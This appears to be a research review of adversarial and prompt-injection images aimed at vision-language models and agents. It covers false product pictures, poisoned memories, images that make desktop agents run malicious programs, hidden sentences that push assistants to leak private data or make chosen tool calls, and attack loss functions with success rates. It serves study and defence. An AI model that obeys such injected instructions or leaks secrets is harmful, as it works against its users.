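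The attack also depended on optimising a small version of the picture, 180 pixels across. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger image gives the optimisation too much freedom. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested the same about their jailbreak images.

The effect on an agent running GPT-4o depended on how the agent processed pictures:

| What GPT-4o receives | Model the attacker optimised on | Attacker's goal achieved |
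|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from an open model | The captioning model itself | 31% |
| Screenshot and its own captions of the pictures | Four CLIP encoders | 19% |
| Screenshot only | Four CLIP encoders | 10% |

Only the last two rows measure transfer. In the first row, the attacker used output-level optimisation on the open captioning model, which then wrote the attacker's text into 92% of its captions. This text could be a long instruction, and GPT-4o received it as ordinary words. The same attack succeeded on 67% of tasks with GPT-4V, the highest rate in the study, but the image never had to work on GPT-4V directly. An attacker can therefore deliver exact words to a closed model if the agent first captions images with an open one.

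When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them contained the false description, but the attack achieved its goal in only half as many tasks. Without captions, the model had to notice a small altered picture in a large screenshot. Wu and colleagues tested this by placing four pictures on a blank page and asking the model to select the one that matched the false description. The attack succeeded 55% of the time when the altered picture was half as wide as the page and had no text beside it, but only 13% of the time when the picture was one-sixteenth as wide as the page and the page also described the original picture. Product listings usually contain such descriptions, which makes a false picture less convincing.

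Checking the agent's work helps only if the attack doesn't affect the check too. The team had GPT-4o judge whether the agent with the open captioning model had done what the user asked, and GPT-4o could make the agent try again. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when GPT-4o received a correct caption, but rose to 36% when it received the attacker's caption.

### False pictures in memory

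Some agents store pictures and conversations and retrieve them when a later question seems related. A false picture can then mislead the agent long after the user shared it, without the repeated instruction that Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, attacked five memory systems in this way. They optimised the images on three CLIP encoders with a budget of 16/255, using the patch matching of FOA-Attack and an added term that moved each image towards a caption of the target. They then attacked five commercial models that they had not used in the optimisation. They aimed to create a false belief, for example that a meal the user had photographed was free of an allergen.

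In one experiment, the user shared an altered picture on a topic that had not come up before. The team later asked questions to see whether the agent repeated the false claim. For comparison, they also stored the target picture itself, which shows roughly what a perfect imitation would achieve. These are the success rates with one of the memory systems, UniversalRAG:

| Model | Altered picture | Target picture itself |
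|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 43.8% |

The altered pictures worked about as well as the real ones. Bouzidi and colleagues infer from the results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini that an altered picture can be more persuasive than the target itself, but chance is a likelier explanation. All the rates except GPT-4o mini's are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 questions. The gaps for GPT-4.1 and Gemini would then amount to two or three answers each.

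In a second experiment, the altered picture replaced one that the user had already discussed in the conversation. The team reports an average success rate of 61.6%, based on how visually similar the agent's response was to the target. This figure is doubtful because the success rate in each of the five memory systems is 89% of the rate at which the system retrieved the altered picture. The ratio would be unlikely to be the same in all five if the score depended on what each agent answered.

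A better measure is the correctness of the answers, which an automatic judge scored from 0 to 1. The average score fell by 0.12 to 0.21, depending on the memory system. The attack therefore damaged the agents' recall, but many answers were still correct because the text of the conversation contained the right information.

This attacker needs more access than a seller does, because they must alter the picture before the user shares it. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest this could happen through a compromised image host, a tampered app component, or a web page with an altered picture that the agent saves. Blurring the pictures heavily lowered the average success rate on GPT-4o mini from 36% to 16%, and heavy JPEG compression lowered it to 19%. Asking a language model to check each caption before storing it had no effect, since the false captions were plausible.

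### Exact programs and chosen clicks

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to get agents that operate a Windows computer to run malicious programs. They hid the attack in part of a desktop background or in a picture posted on social media, where it covered about one-seventh of the screen. One program, 33 tokens long, used up the computer's memory, and the other, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the target exactly.

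The team used output-level optimisation on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model, until the model gave every token of the program a probability above 99%. An image optimised for one user request on one screen often worked with other requests, but never on a screen with a different layout of icons or posts. The team then optimised each image over 12 requests and 12 screens. For the last row below, they optimised one image on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision and tested it on a fourth.

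| What was new in the test | Most likely token always chosen | Tokens chosen at random by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Requests, screens and screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| The model | 0% | 0% |

The screen parser is software that labels the buttons and text on the screen for the model. The image could also take over an agent partway through a task. When the agent had first navigated to the social media site by itself, the two programs ran in 67% and 42% of tests on new screens. In these tests, the model always chose the most likely token.

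The image failed on the new model even though that model was very similar to the three surrogates. The surrogates were the 11-billion-parameter model before and after training to follow instructions, and the 90-billion-parameter model after that training. The image succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on each. The new model was the 90-billion-parameter model without the instruction training. On that model, the image made the target program slightly more probable, but the program never appeared. Most of what Aichberger and colleagues call transfer is success with new requests, screens and parsers on a model that the attacker already had.

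Clicking a chosen button requires less text than writing a program. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested in *MIRAGE* whether an advertiser could cause such a click by altering a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot. They used an image generator to redraw the region slightly and then changed its darkest pixels by up to 16/255. Their main agent, SeeAct, first describes its next action in words and then selects the matching element on the page. An attack counted as a success only if the agent chose both the right action and the right element.

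On 163 tasks from real websites, the attack worked 70% to 97% of the time when the surrogate was also the victim. The team then tested the images on other models and compared them with a plain written instruction in the same region:

| Surrogate | Victim | Optimised image | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Phi-4 | 14.6% | 3.7% |
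| Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-VL | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | 8.9% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 5.5% |

The images probably had a small effect on the two commercial models. Three other attacks in the same test succeeded on only 2% to 3% of tasks with those models, so the agents rarely chose the attacker's button by accident. The optimised images had an average success rate of 10.5%, only slightly higher than the written instruction's 8.9%, but people are much less likely to notice the images.

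Dai and colleagues call the attack's transfer to closed models "inherently limited" and blame a trade-off between transfer and stealth. The small region and the perturbation budget probably make transfer harder. With the same budget of 16/255, images that imitate another picture succeed far more often on closed models, but those attacks can alter the whole picture. Another likely cause of the weak transfer is that Dai and colleagues optimised each image for an exact text on a single surrogate. They suggest that matching CLIP vectors instead could extend the attack to closed models.

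Some agents output the coordinates of a click directly, without first describing the image. *MissClick* (2026) tested attacks on two models that do this, UGround and OS-Atlas, by optimising images on one and showing them to the other. Attacks without a chosen target succeeded in 14% to 55% of cases, depending on the method and the direction of transfer. Attacks with a chosen target succeeded in only 2% to 9%.

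### Drawing attention to one product

An attacker can also try to influence an agent's choice without making the product look like something else. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built a web shop that showed an agent five items of clothing or accessories that all fitted the user's request. The attacker could alter one product photograph by up to 8/255 but did not know where on the page it would appear or which products would surround it.

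Since the position was unknown, the attacker could not optimise for a click at fixed coordinates. Seip and Hein's method, PRAC, targets attention instead. For each token t of the model's answer, let A(t, P) be the attention that t gives to the attacker's photograph and A(t, V) the attention it gives to the whole screenshot. PRAC changes the pixels to maximise the average of

log [A(t, P) / A(t, V)]

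over the answer tokens and parts of the model that attend most to the image. A model that attends mainly to one product should be more likely to choose it. With a separate image for each model, agents running on four open models chose the attacker's product 84% of the time on average, compared with 21% for unaltered photographs. Output-level optimisation reached 61%.

Seip and Hein then optimised a single image for each product on three surrogates together: Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL. They tested it on fine-tuned versions of two of these models and on two commercial models. These are the results for agents that act without explaining their reasoning first:

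| Model | Relation to the surrogates | Unaltered photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Surrogate | 20.2% | 73.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | Surrogate | 23.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-VL | Surrogate | 20.1% | 76.1% |
| SEA-LION-VL | Fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL | 20.2% | 74.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL | 20.0% | 33.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | Fine-tuned from GLM-4.6V | 22.2% | 63.2% |
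| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None known | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | None known | 20.5% | 17.6% |

The attack kept its full effect on two of the fine-tuned models but lost most of it on Cosmos-Reason2. A private shopping agent built on a public model may therefore inherit the weakness. The effect did not transfer to the commercial models. When the agents explained their reasoning first, the attack raised the rate on Gemini by between one and four percentage points, depending on the prompt, and lowered it on GPT by three or four. Seip and Hein chose small commercial models because they expected these to be closest in size to the surrogates, so the test does not show whether the attack transfers to larger ones.

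PRAC thus failed to transfer to unrelated models even though it only needed them to choose an item, not produce exact words. A plausible reason is that the altered photograph still shows the same shirt, so nothing leads a new model to select it if the model's attention does not respond to the perturbation. A buyer's agent that identifies a phone as white, however, has a good reason to select it.

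Seip and Hein also tried Wu's CLIP attack, which researchers also re-tested on tool calls in 2026. It had no effect on the four open models, which chose the attacker's product 19.7% of the time. The test cannot establish Seip and Hein's conclusion that CLIP vectors do not transfer to these models, because they allowed only half of Wu's perturbation budget. They also measured only which product the agent chose, and an agent may misperceive a shirt and still have no reason to buy it.

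Ordinary JPEG compression also weakens PRAC. Saving the altered photographs at quality 75 reduced the success rate to between 19% and 28% on the four open models, close to the rate for unaltered photographs. When Seip and Hein included the compression in the optimisation, the rates recovered to between 32% and 53%. A seller would therefore have to know or guess how the shop compresses its pictures, even when the agent runs on an open model.

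## Can a transferred image make a commercial assistant say chosen words or call a tool?

A transferred image can make some commercial assistants repeat a short phrase, but there is very little evidence that it can make them call a chosen tool. The strongest attack result is from CoTTA, a method by Ding and colleagues that hid sentences in pictures and succeeded on most images with GPT and Gemini. When another team used CoTTA to try to produce exact tool calls, it succeeded at most 10% of the time on any model.

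### Hiding a sentence in a photograph

CoTTA writes the attacker's sentence across the middle of the picture in very faint letters, then adds a perturbation optimised at the encoder level. The letters and the perturbation together stay within a budget of 16/255. The optimisation also adjusts the size and angle of the letters.

The target is a picture G of the sentence in white letters on a black background. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, the attacker changes the pixels to maximise

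S(x′) = cos(E(x′), E(G)) + cos(E(x′), T(z)) + meanⱼ cos(Eⱼ(x′), Eⱼ(G)),

where E and T are the image and text parts of an encoder, z is the sentence, and Eⱼ gives the vector of patch j. The altered picture thus has to resemble the sentence itself as well as a picture of it. The attacker also adjusts G at every step, moving its vector towards the sentence's and away from the altered picture's. Ding and colleagues expect this moving target to improve transfer.

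The experiment had two tasks, with 100 images for each. In the first, the user asked for a caption, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend searching for a website. In the second, the user asked a school science question about the picture, and the attacker wanted the answer "none of the above". A language model rated how similar each answer was to the attacker's sentence, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success.

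| Task and measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, success rate | 74% | 53% | 81% | 7% |
| Caption, average similarity | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Science question, success rate | 82% | 58% | 79% | 2% |
| Science question, average similarity | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

In a larger captioning test with 1,000 images, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-5 and 73% of the time on Gemini.

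The average similarities suggest that the captions seldom delivered the sentence as the attacker wanted. Even if every failed answer scored zero, the successful captions averaged at most 0.47. A caption reporting that the picture contains the words "Search ICML" would plausibly get such a score, but the assistant would not be recommending anything to the user. In the terms used for other attacks, this is redirection, because the model accurately describes a picture of a sentence.

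The successes on the science questions matched the target phrase much more closely. The average similarity almost equals the success rate, so nearly every success must have been a close match. But the questions come from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice collection, and the target, "none of the above", is a reasonable reply when a picture no longer shows what the question asks about. The weakest attacks in the same test produced that reply at most 3% of the time, so the models rarely gave it unprompted, but those attacks may also have disrupted the pictures less. A target phrase that could not pass for an answer would have shown how much of the effect came from the hidden words.

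Ding and colleagues tested each part of CoTTA by removing it and having GPT-4o caption the resulting images. Removing the faint text lowered the success rate from 74% to 54%, and removing the match to the picture of the sentence lowered it to 22%. Removing the match to the sentence's own vector, or keeping the target picture fixed, lowered it by only four to six percentage points, which could be chance with 100 images.

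Most of CoTTA's success therefore comes from imitating a picture. M-Attack and FOA-Attack also worked fairly well when their target was a picture of the sentence. FOA-Attack succeeded on 42% of captions with GPT-4o and 69% with Gemini, while Wu's method, which matches only text vectors, succeeded on 3% and 4%. The faint letters make CoTTA partly a rendered-text injection, but they had little effect alone unless the user asked about text in the picture.

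### Private data and exact tool calls

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested CoTTA and two other optimised attacks under much stricter conditions. The study paired each of 100 scanned documents with an ordinary user question, such as a request to find a particular detail on the page. The attacker controlled only the image, so the attack had to work despite the user's clear request.

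In one scenario, the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained an invented person's private details and an instruction not to reveal them. An attack succeeded if the answer included the detail the attacker wanted. In the other scenario, the model had a tool that it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called that tool with the exact arguments the attacker had chosen. Describing the call, or writing code that would make it, did not count.

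The target models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models. CoTTA extracted private data in at most 1% of trials on each model. It produced the intended tool call in 10% of trials with Gemini and none with GPT-5.5 or Claude. Wu's CLIP method scored 0% in every test, even without its limit on how much the pixels could change.

Gemini's 10% may be due more to CoTTA's faint letters than to its optimised pixels. In a separate test with written text, Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast until the text almost blended into the page. The success rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini, so Gemini could also have read CoTTA's letters. Running CoTTA without the letters would have shown which mattered more.

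The team also built an output-level attack, TransferEns, to find out whether better surrogates would help. They optimised each image on three small open VLMs, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, to make the models more likely to write the attacker's text in reply to the user's question. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation. These surrogates could process documents at higher resolution than CLIP encoders can.

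TransferEns scored 0% on every victim in both scenarios, including Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, which are larger versions of models used as surrogates. Aichberger's team had earlier failed to make a close relative of its surrogates run a program, and the TransferEns result extends that finding to recent commercial models.

### Why the two teams' results differ

The gap between 74% and 0% looks like a contradiction, but the experiments had little in common:

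| | Ding and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Caption a picture or answer a science question | Answer a question about a document |
| Attacker's goal | A short phrase | A private detail or a tool call |
| Success | Similarity above 0.3 | The exact detail or exact call |
| Commercial victims | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
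| Images | Photographs and question illustrations | Scanned documents |

Differences in goals and scoring rules probably explain most of the gap. Suppose CoTTA made GPT-5.5 report that a document contained an instruction to pay a bill. Ding's judge might count that as a success because the answer would repeat much of the attacker's sentence, but Chen's rule would count it as a failure because no payment took place. Revealing private data also requires more than repetition, since the attacker doesn't know the data and can't put it in the image.

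The user's request also matters. A request for a caption helps the attacker because a caption is supposed to include any prominent words in the picture. A question about one line of a document gives the model no reason to mention a website or call a tool. CoTTA did well on the science questions despite a competing request, but the attacker's phrase could serve as an answer to those questions.

Differences between the victim models could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two teams' results. CoTTA was less successful on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, which suggests that newer GPT models may resist it better. But Claude 4.6 was easier to fool with imitations of photographs than Claude 3.5. Since the two teams attacked no commercial model in common, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

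Image resolution is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues note that CoTTA and Wu's method can optimise images only at the fixed, low resolution that CLIP encoders accept, which may be enough for a photograph of a dog but loses much of the small print on a scanned page. Because TransferEns fails even at higher resolution, they conclude that the main obstacle is transfer itself. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow for CoTTA, which differs from TransferEns in method as well as resolution. An encoder-level attack adapted to large documents might do better.

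Chen's team also did not report repeating Ding's captioning test. If their version of CoTTA had reproduced the 74% on GPT-4o, readers could be sure that the later failures came from the harder task, not a difference in implementation. Testing the newer victim models on the same images with a captioning request would then have shown how much the results depended on the models.

### What the re-test leaves open

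TransferEns is a limited test of output-level optimisation. Its largest surrogate has four billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues do not mention using random crops, rotations or other transformations during optimisation. Such transformations were important for M-Attack and UltraBreak. UltraBreak's loss rewards similar meanings, so it might be less useful for tool calls, where a synonym in an argument makes the call fail.

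The results also cover only the six victims and leave out how often TransferEns worked on its own surrogates. If the optimisation rarely produced the attacker's text even there, the zeros would be weak evidence about transfer. This probably doesn't explain the zeros, because other teams have easily controlled open models with unrestricted images, but a high success rate on the surrogates would have ruled it out.

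Zero successes in 100 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. That rate might be useful to an attacker who can put images in thousands of emails, though it would be useless to one who sends a single image to a chosen person.

*CrossMPI* is a more elaborate output-level attack that does use transformations. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 66% on models the attacker cannot inspect. All six target models were open, so the result doesn't directly show whether the attack works on commercial assistants. The team used GPT-5.4 mini only to write descriptions of the original pictures.

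CrossMPI tries to make the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. In one test, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the attacker wants the model to behave as if it had been shown a sheep and asked to name the animal. If q is the user's question, q* the attacker's question, x* the sheep picture and y the desired answer, the main part of the loss is

L(x′) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x′, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + α Σₗ ‖Hₗ(q, x′) − Hₗ(q*, x*)‖².

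The first term is the usual output-level loss. The second, weighted by α, compares vectors inside the language model, where Hₗ denotes those at layer l. The attacker uses only a few middle layers, where the question appears to affect how the model processes the picture. Yang and colleagues found these layers by training small classifiers to recognise dog breeds from each layer's vectors. In the middle layers, the classifiers' accuracy fell when the question's meaning changed but stayed fairly steady when only the wording changed.

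The success rates vary greatly between victims. For each victim, this table uses the surrogate that gave the best result:

| Victim | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 version) | 28% | 27% | 53% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna version) | 90% | 70% | 52% |
| InstructBLIP | 91% | 94% | 82% |
| BLIP-2 | 96% | 93% | 81% |
| BLIVA | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 29% | 21% |

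The three columns are different collections of pictures. The first five models are closely related and reuse parts of BLIP-2, and the surrogates that worked best on them came from the same group. Qwen2.5-VL is the only victim outside that group, and its best surrogate was its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. With surrogates from the BLIP-2 group, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on only 2% to 10% of MSCOCO and TextVQA images. Choosing the best surrogate after the tests also inflates the 66% average, because an attacker who cannot test the victim would have to guess which surrogate to use.

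The 29% success rate against Qwen2.5-VL on ImageNet may not reflect any effect of CrossMPI. Images made with an ordinary output-level attack scored up to 27% on the same model, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often an unaltered picture would pass their test. A simpler encoder-level attack, which only matched CLIP vectors, did better than CrossMPI on this model, scoring 56% in one of their tables and 67% in another, although CrossMPI did better on TextVQA.

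The evidence for targeting the middle layers is also weak. With one MiniGPT-4 model as the surrogate and the other as the victim, the attack succeeded on 90% of images when it used the middle layers, 89% with the earliest layers and 87% with the last. Judging by the percentages, each test probably used only about 100 images, so such small differences could be due to chance.

Two further limits would matter against a commercial assistant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know the user's question in advance. JPEG compression also reduced the success rate on MSCOCO, from 100% to 13% for the surrogate and from 90% to 6% for the other MiniGPT-4 model.

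### Legible instructions transfer better

Chen's own attack adds a line of legible text to the top of the document, without pixel optimisation. Another language model repeatedly rewrites the line based on the target model's responses. The line contains an instruction to produce a particular output but no argument for abandoning the user's request. With up to 1,600 queries per document, the attack produced the exact tool call in 47% of trials on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It extracted private data from all three in at least 90% of trials.

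Those rates are query-assisted, because the attacker tuned the text on the victim. To measure transfer, the team tuned it on Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried it on the other two commercial models. They also tested text tuned on the right model but with a different document and question:

| Text written on the image | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction describing the attacker's goal | 9% | 18% |
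| Line requesting the exact output, without tuning | 6% | 32% |
| Line tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 39% |
| Line tuned on the victim with a different document | 30% | 56% |
| Line tuned on the victim with the same document | 47% | 85% |

The transfer rates of 20% and 39% are raw success rates. Chen and colleagues also report what percentage of the attack's success carried over to another model, but they describe these percentages as shares of the successes on Claude in one place and calculate them from the victims' own success rates in another.

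Written text therefore triggers tool calls on models that the attacker never queried, which none of the optimised attacks did reliably. Tuning the text on Claude accounts for only part of this transfer. On Gemini, the tuned text did seven percentage points better than the untuned line, a difference that could be chance with 100 documents. On GPT-5.5, tuning raised the rate from 6% to 20%, so some of what worked on Claude carried over.

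The text also has to be fairly easy to see to work on some models. Moving it away from the top of the page lowered the success rate from 47% to between 0% and 18% on GPT-5.5 and Claude, and very small letters lowered it to 5% and 7%. A user who looked at the document would have a good chance of noticing text that works on these models. Gemini is more worrying because it followed text that almost matched the background.

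Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, found much higher success rates for written text on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, when the user made no request. They sent only a photograph with an instruction written on it to output a fixed word. With conspicuous purple text, 12 wordings of the instruction succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. When they blended the text into the photograph, the best configuration succeeded 64% of the time.

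The contrast with Chen's results is consistent with a user's request protecting the model, but the comparison is loose because GPT-4 Turbo is several generations older than GPT-5.5 and repeating one word is far easier than making a valid tool call. Nagaraja and colleagues also found that smaller text succeeded less often when there was no competing request. Among the eight most successful wordings, reducing the text size from 0.30 to 0.20 on their scale lowered the average success rate from 38% to 10%.

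If an attacker can also send text, adding an image can help trigger a harmful tool call. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an agent program, receiving messages from strangers in a public chat. Its instructions included a warning not to obey such messages. Text alone made GPT-5.5 call the attacker's tool in 0% of trials and Gemini in 32%. Combining text with a tuned image raised those rates to 90% and 100%. One of the images also worked on a real OpenClaw installation running Gemini. The researchers had tuned the images on the same models they attacked, so these results don't show that the images transfer between models.

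Simple defences made written text succeed less often but did not stop it on every model. Halving a document's resolution and enlarging it again cut the tool-call rate from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 57% on Gemini. Supplying a separate transcript of the page, marked as untrusted, lowered the rates to 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude and 5% on Gemini. The attacker had not adapted the text to these defences, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

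### What the laboratories publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have published prompt injection rates, but these generally do not separate instructions in images from instructions in ordinary text, so they do not supply the missing evidence.

The image-input section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests whether the model responds safely when the user is the attacker and combines pictures and text in forbidden requests. For instructions hidden in third-party content, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This average covers indirect injection as a whole. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says such instructions can arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or tool responses. Some of these could include images.

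Anthropic gives a more detailed breakdown of attack success by environment. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, while a single attempt on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the graphical interface rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Such agents usually work from screenshots, so some of the malicious text may have reached the model as pixels. But the reported rates don't separate those cases from others, and they don't measure the success of optimised perturbations.

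Later Claude models resisted attacks much better in browser tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Chen's team did not test Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so its results may overstate how vulnerable the newest models are to written text.

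The attack's success may also depend on how the image reaches the model. Chen and colleagues supplied each document in the user's message, as if someone had uploaded a file. They expect their attack to work less well when a tool returns the image, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user. An agent that takes its own screenshots may therefore be better protected than a chatbot whose user uploads the same page, but the team did not test this.

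## Why might a false picture transfer when an instruction does not?

A false picture may transfer because separately trained models learn to recognise the same things, while nothing in their training makes them respond alike to an instruction hidden in pixels. Gupta and colleagues offer the most developed theory of the difference. They argue that an attack on the input can transfer, but an attack on a model's internal vectors transfers only if the other model's vectors line up with them. They count image attacks on a VLM as the second kind because each VLM's connector produces vectors in its own way. Their mathematics is sound, but the theory fits images less well than they suggest and doesn't explain why false pictures transfer.

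### Two networks with the same outputs

Take a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and computes its output as w·φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two differences cancel:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

The networks therefore give the same output for every input, although their internal vectors differ. If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly.

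Suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal vector instead. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, then Qδ is (0, 1), so the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change.

For a given length of δ, the attacker does most damage to the first network by pointing δ along w. The share of that damage that carries over to the second network is

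R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, R is zero on average and its expected size is about √(2/πH), because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. With H = 4,096, the vector length in many language models of seven or eight billion parameters, the expected size is about 0.0125. The chance that it reaches 0.1 is below 3 in a billion. The attack would typically keep about one-eightieth of its effect, and half the time it would push the second network the wrong way.

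### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers of the same design, which differed only in the random numbers used in training. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign 20 photographs of one category to another category they chose. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the optimisation. Perturbations added to the vectors at later layers hardly transferred, even when the team optimised them on seven classifiers at once. Perturbations at the first layer occasionally transferred better, perhaps because the classifiers' vectors had not yet diverged much.

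The team then attacked language models with soft prompts, which are adjustable vectors placed before the user's words. Soft prompts resemble images in a VLM, which the connector also turns into vectors that need not match any word. The team optimised 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models with the same vector length. Across eight models in three groups, the soft prompts almost never worked on a model other than the one they were optimised on. This evidence is weaker than the classifier results because the attack's strength on the original model varied widely from run to run.

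Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning. These versions' vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. This fits the theory, although fine-tuned copies also behave alike in most other ways.

Text jailbreaks succeeded on the 16 Prismatic VLMs, while image jailbreaks failed. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference to whether the text transferred, but the models received no image in that test, so their encoders weren't used. The test therefore doesn't show which part of the model stops image jailbreaks from transferring.

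### Is the connector where models diverge?

To find that part, Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that different VLMs gave to 100 photographs after the vision encoder, after the connector, and at the language model's last layer. After the connector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had very similar vectors again. When the team skipped the encoder and connector and optimised perturbations directly on the vectors that enter the language model, the perturbations transferred.

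They conclude that the attack fails to transfer because the connectors change images in such different ways. This is consistent with the failure that Schaeffer's team saw when two models differed only in how their connectors were trained. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, describes mismatched connectors as a natural defence and argues that the same altered pixels produce perpendicular vectors in different models.

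The attack that skips the connector is impossible on a closed assistant, where users can upload images but can't insert vectors. Its success is also hard to reconcile with the failure of soft prompts, which enter the language model at the same place. The results probably differ because the soft-prompt test used language models from different developers, while many Prismatic VLMs contain the same or closely related ones. If so, skipping the connector restores transfer only between VLMs with related language models, and the connector is only one of the barriers to transfer from an open surrogate to a commercial victim.

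### Pixels are shared input too

An image file is the same for every model that receives it, so altering its pixels is an attack on the input. In the derivation, such an attack transfers perfectly between networks with the same outputs, however different their internal vectors are. The matrix Q blocks transfer only when the attacker adds the same δ directly to both networks' vectors. With an image, the second model uses its own encoder and connector, and its language model has learned to interpret the vectors they produce. Two VLMs can therefore both recognise a dog even if their connectors produce different vectors, so the difference in vectors can't by itself explain why an adversarial image fails to transfer.

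Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input to a VLM, and that an image is more like a disturbance of its internal activity, "akin to a Neuralink implant in a human brain". The comparison suits VLMs made by adding vision to a finished language model, the only kind they studied. But models don't fully share text either. They can be given the same characters, much as they can be given the same pixels, but they divide text into tokens in different ways.

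The team also acknowledges that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. When two models don't compute the same function, it is simpler to compare how they respond to the pixels. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two models' scores for the attacker's goal. A small pixel change δ raises the scores by about g₁·δ and g₂·δ, so an attacker who follows g₁ raises the second model's score only to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. If the gradients were unrelated, their cosine would have a size of about 0.002 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, according to the formula for random directions.

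For the goal "describe a dog", the gradients should agree much more closely than that, because both models had to learn what dogs look like. Ordinary training gives them no comparable reason to agree on which pixels lead to a particular web address or tool call. This would explain why false pictures transfer better than instructions, regardless of what the connectors do. Researchers could test it on open models by measuring whether gradients agree more between models for a false caption than for a hidden instruction.

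### Does common encoder training explain the false pictures?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer of false pictures to low-level visual features that different models share. They add that their altered images contain faint traces of recognisable content, which may be part of the reason. Earlier work on image classifiers had pointed to more abstract shared features. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich (2019) altered pixels to change a classifier's internal features, and the resulting images transferred better than those made with competition-winning methods. An attacker can therefore use a model's internal features to choose a perturbation without losing transfer, as long as the perturbation is made to the pixels.

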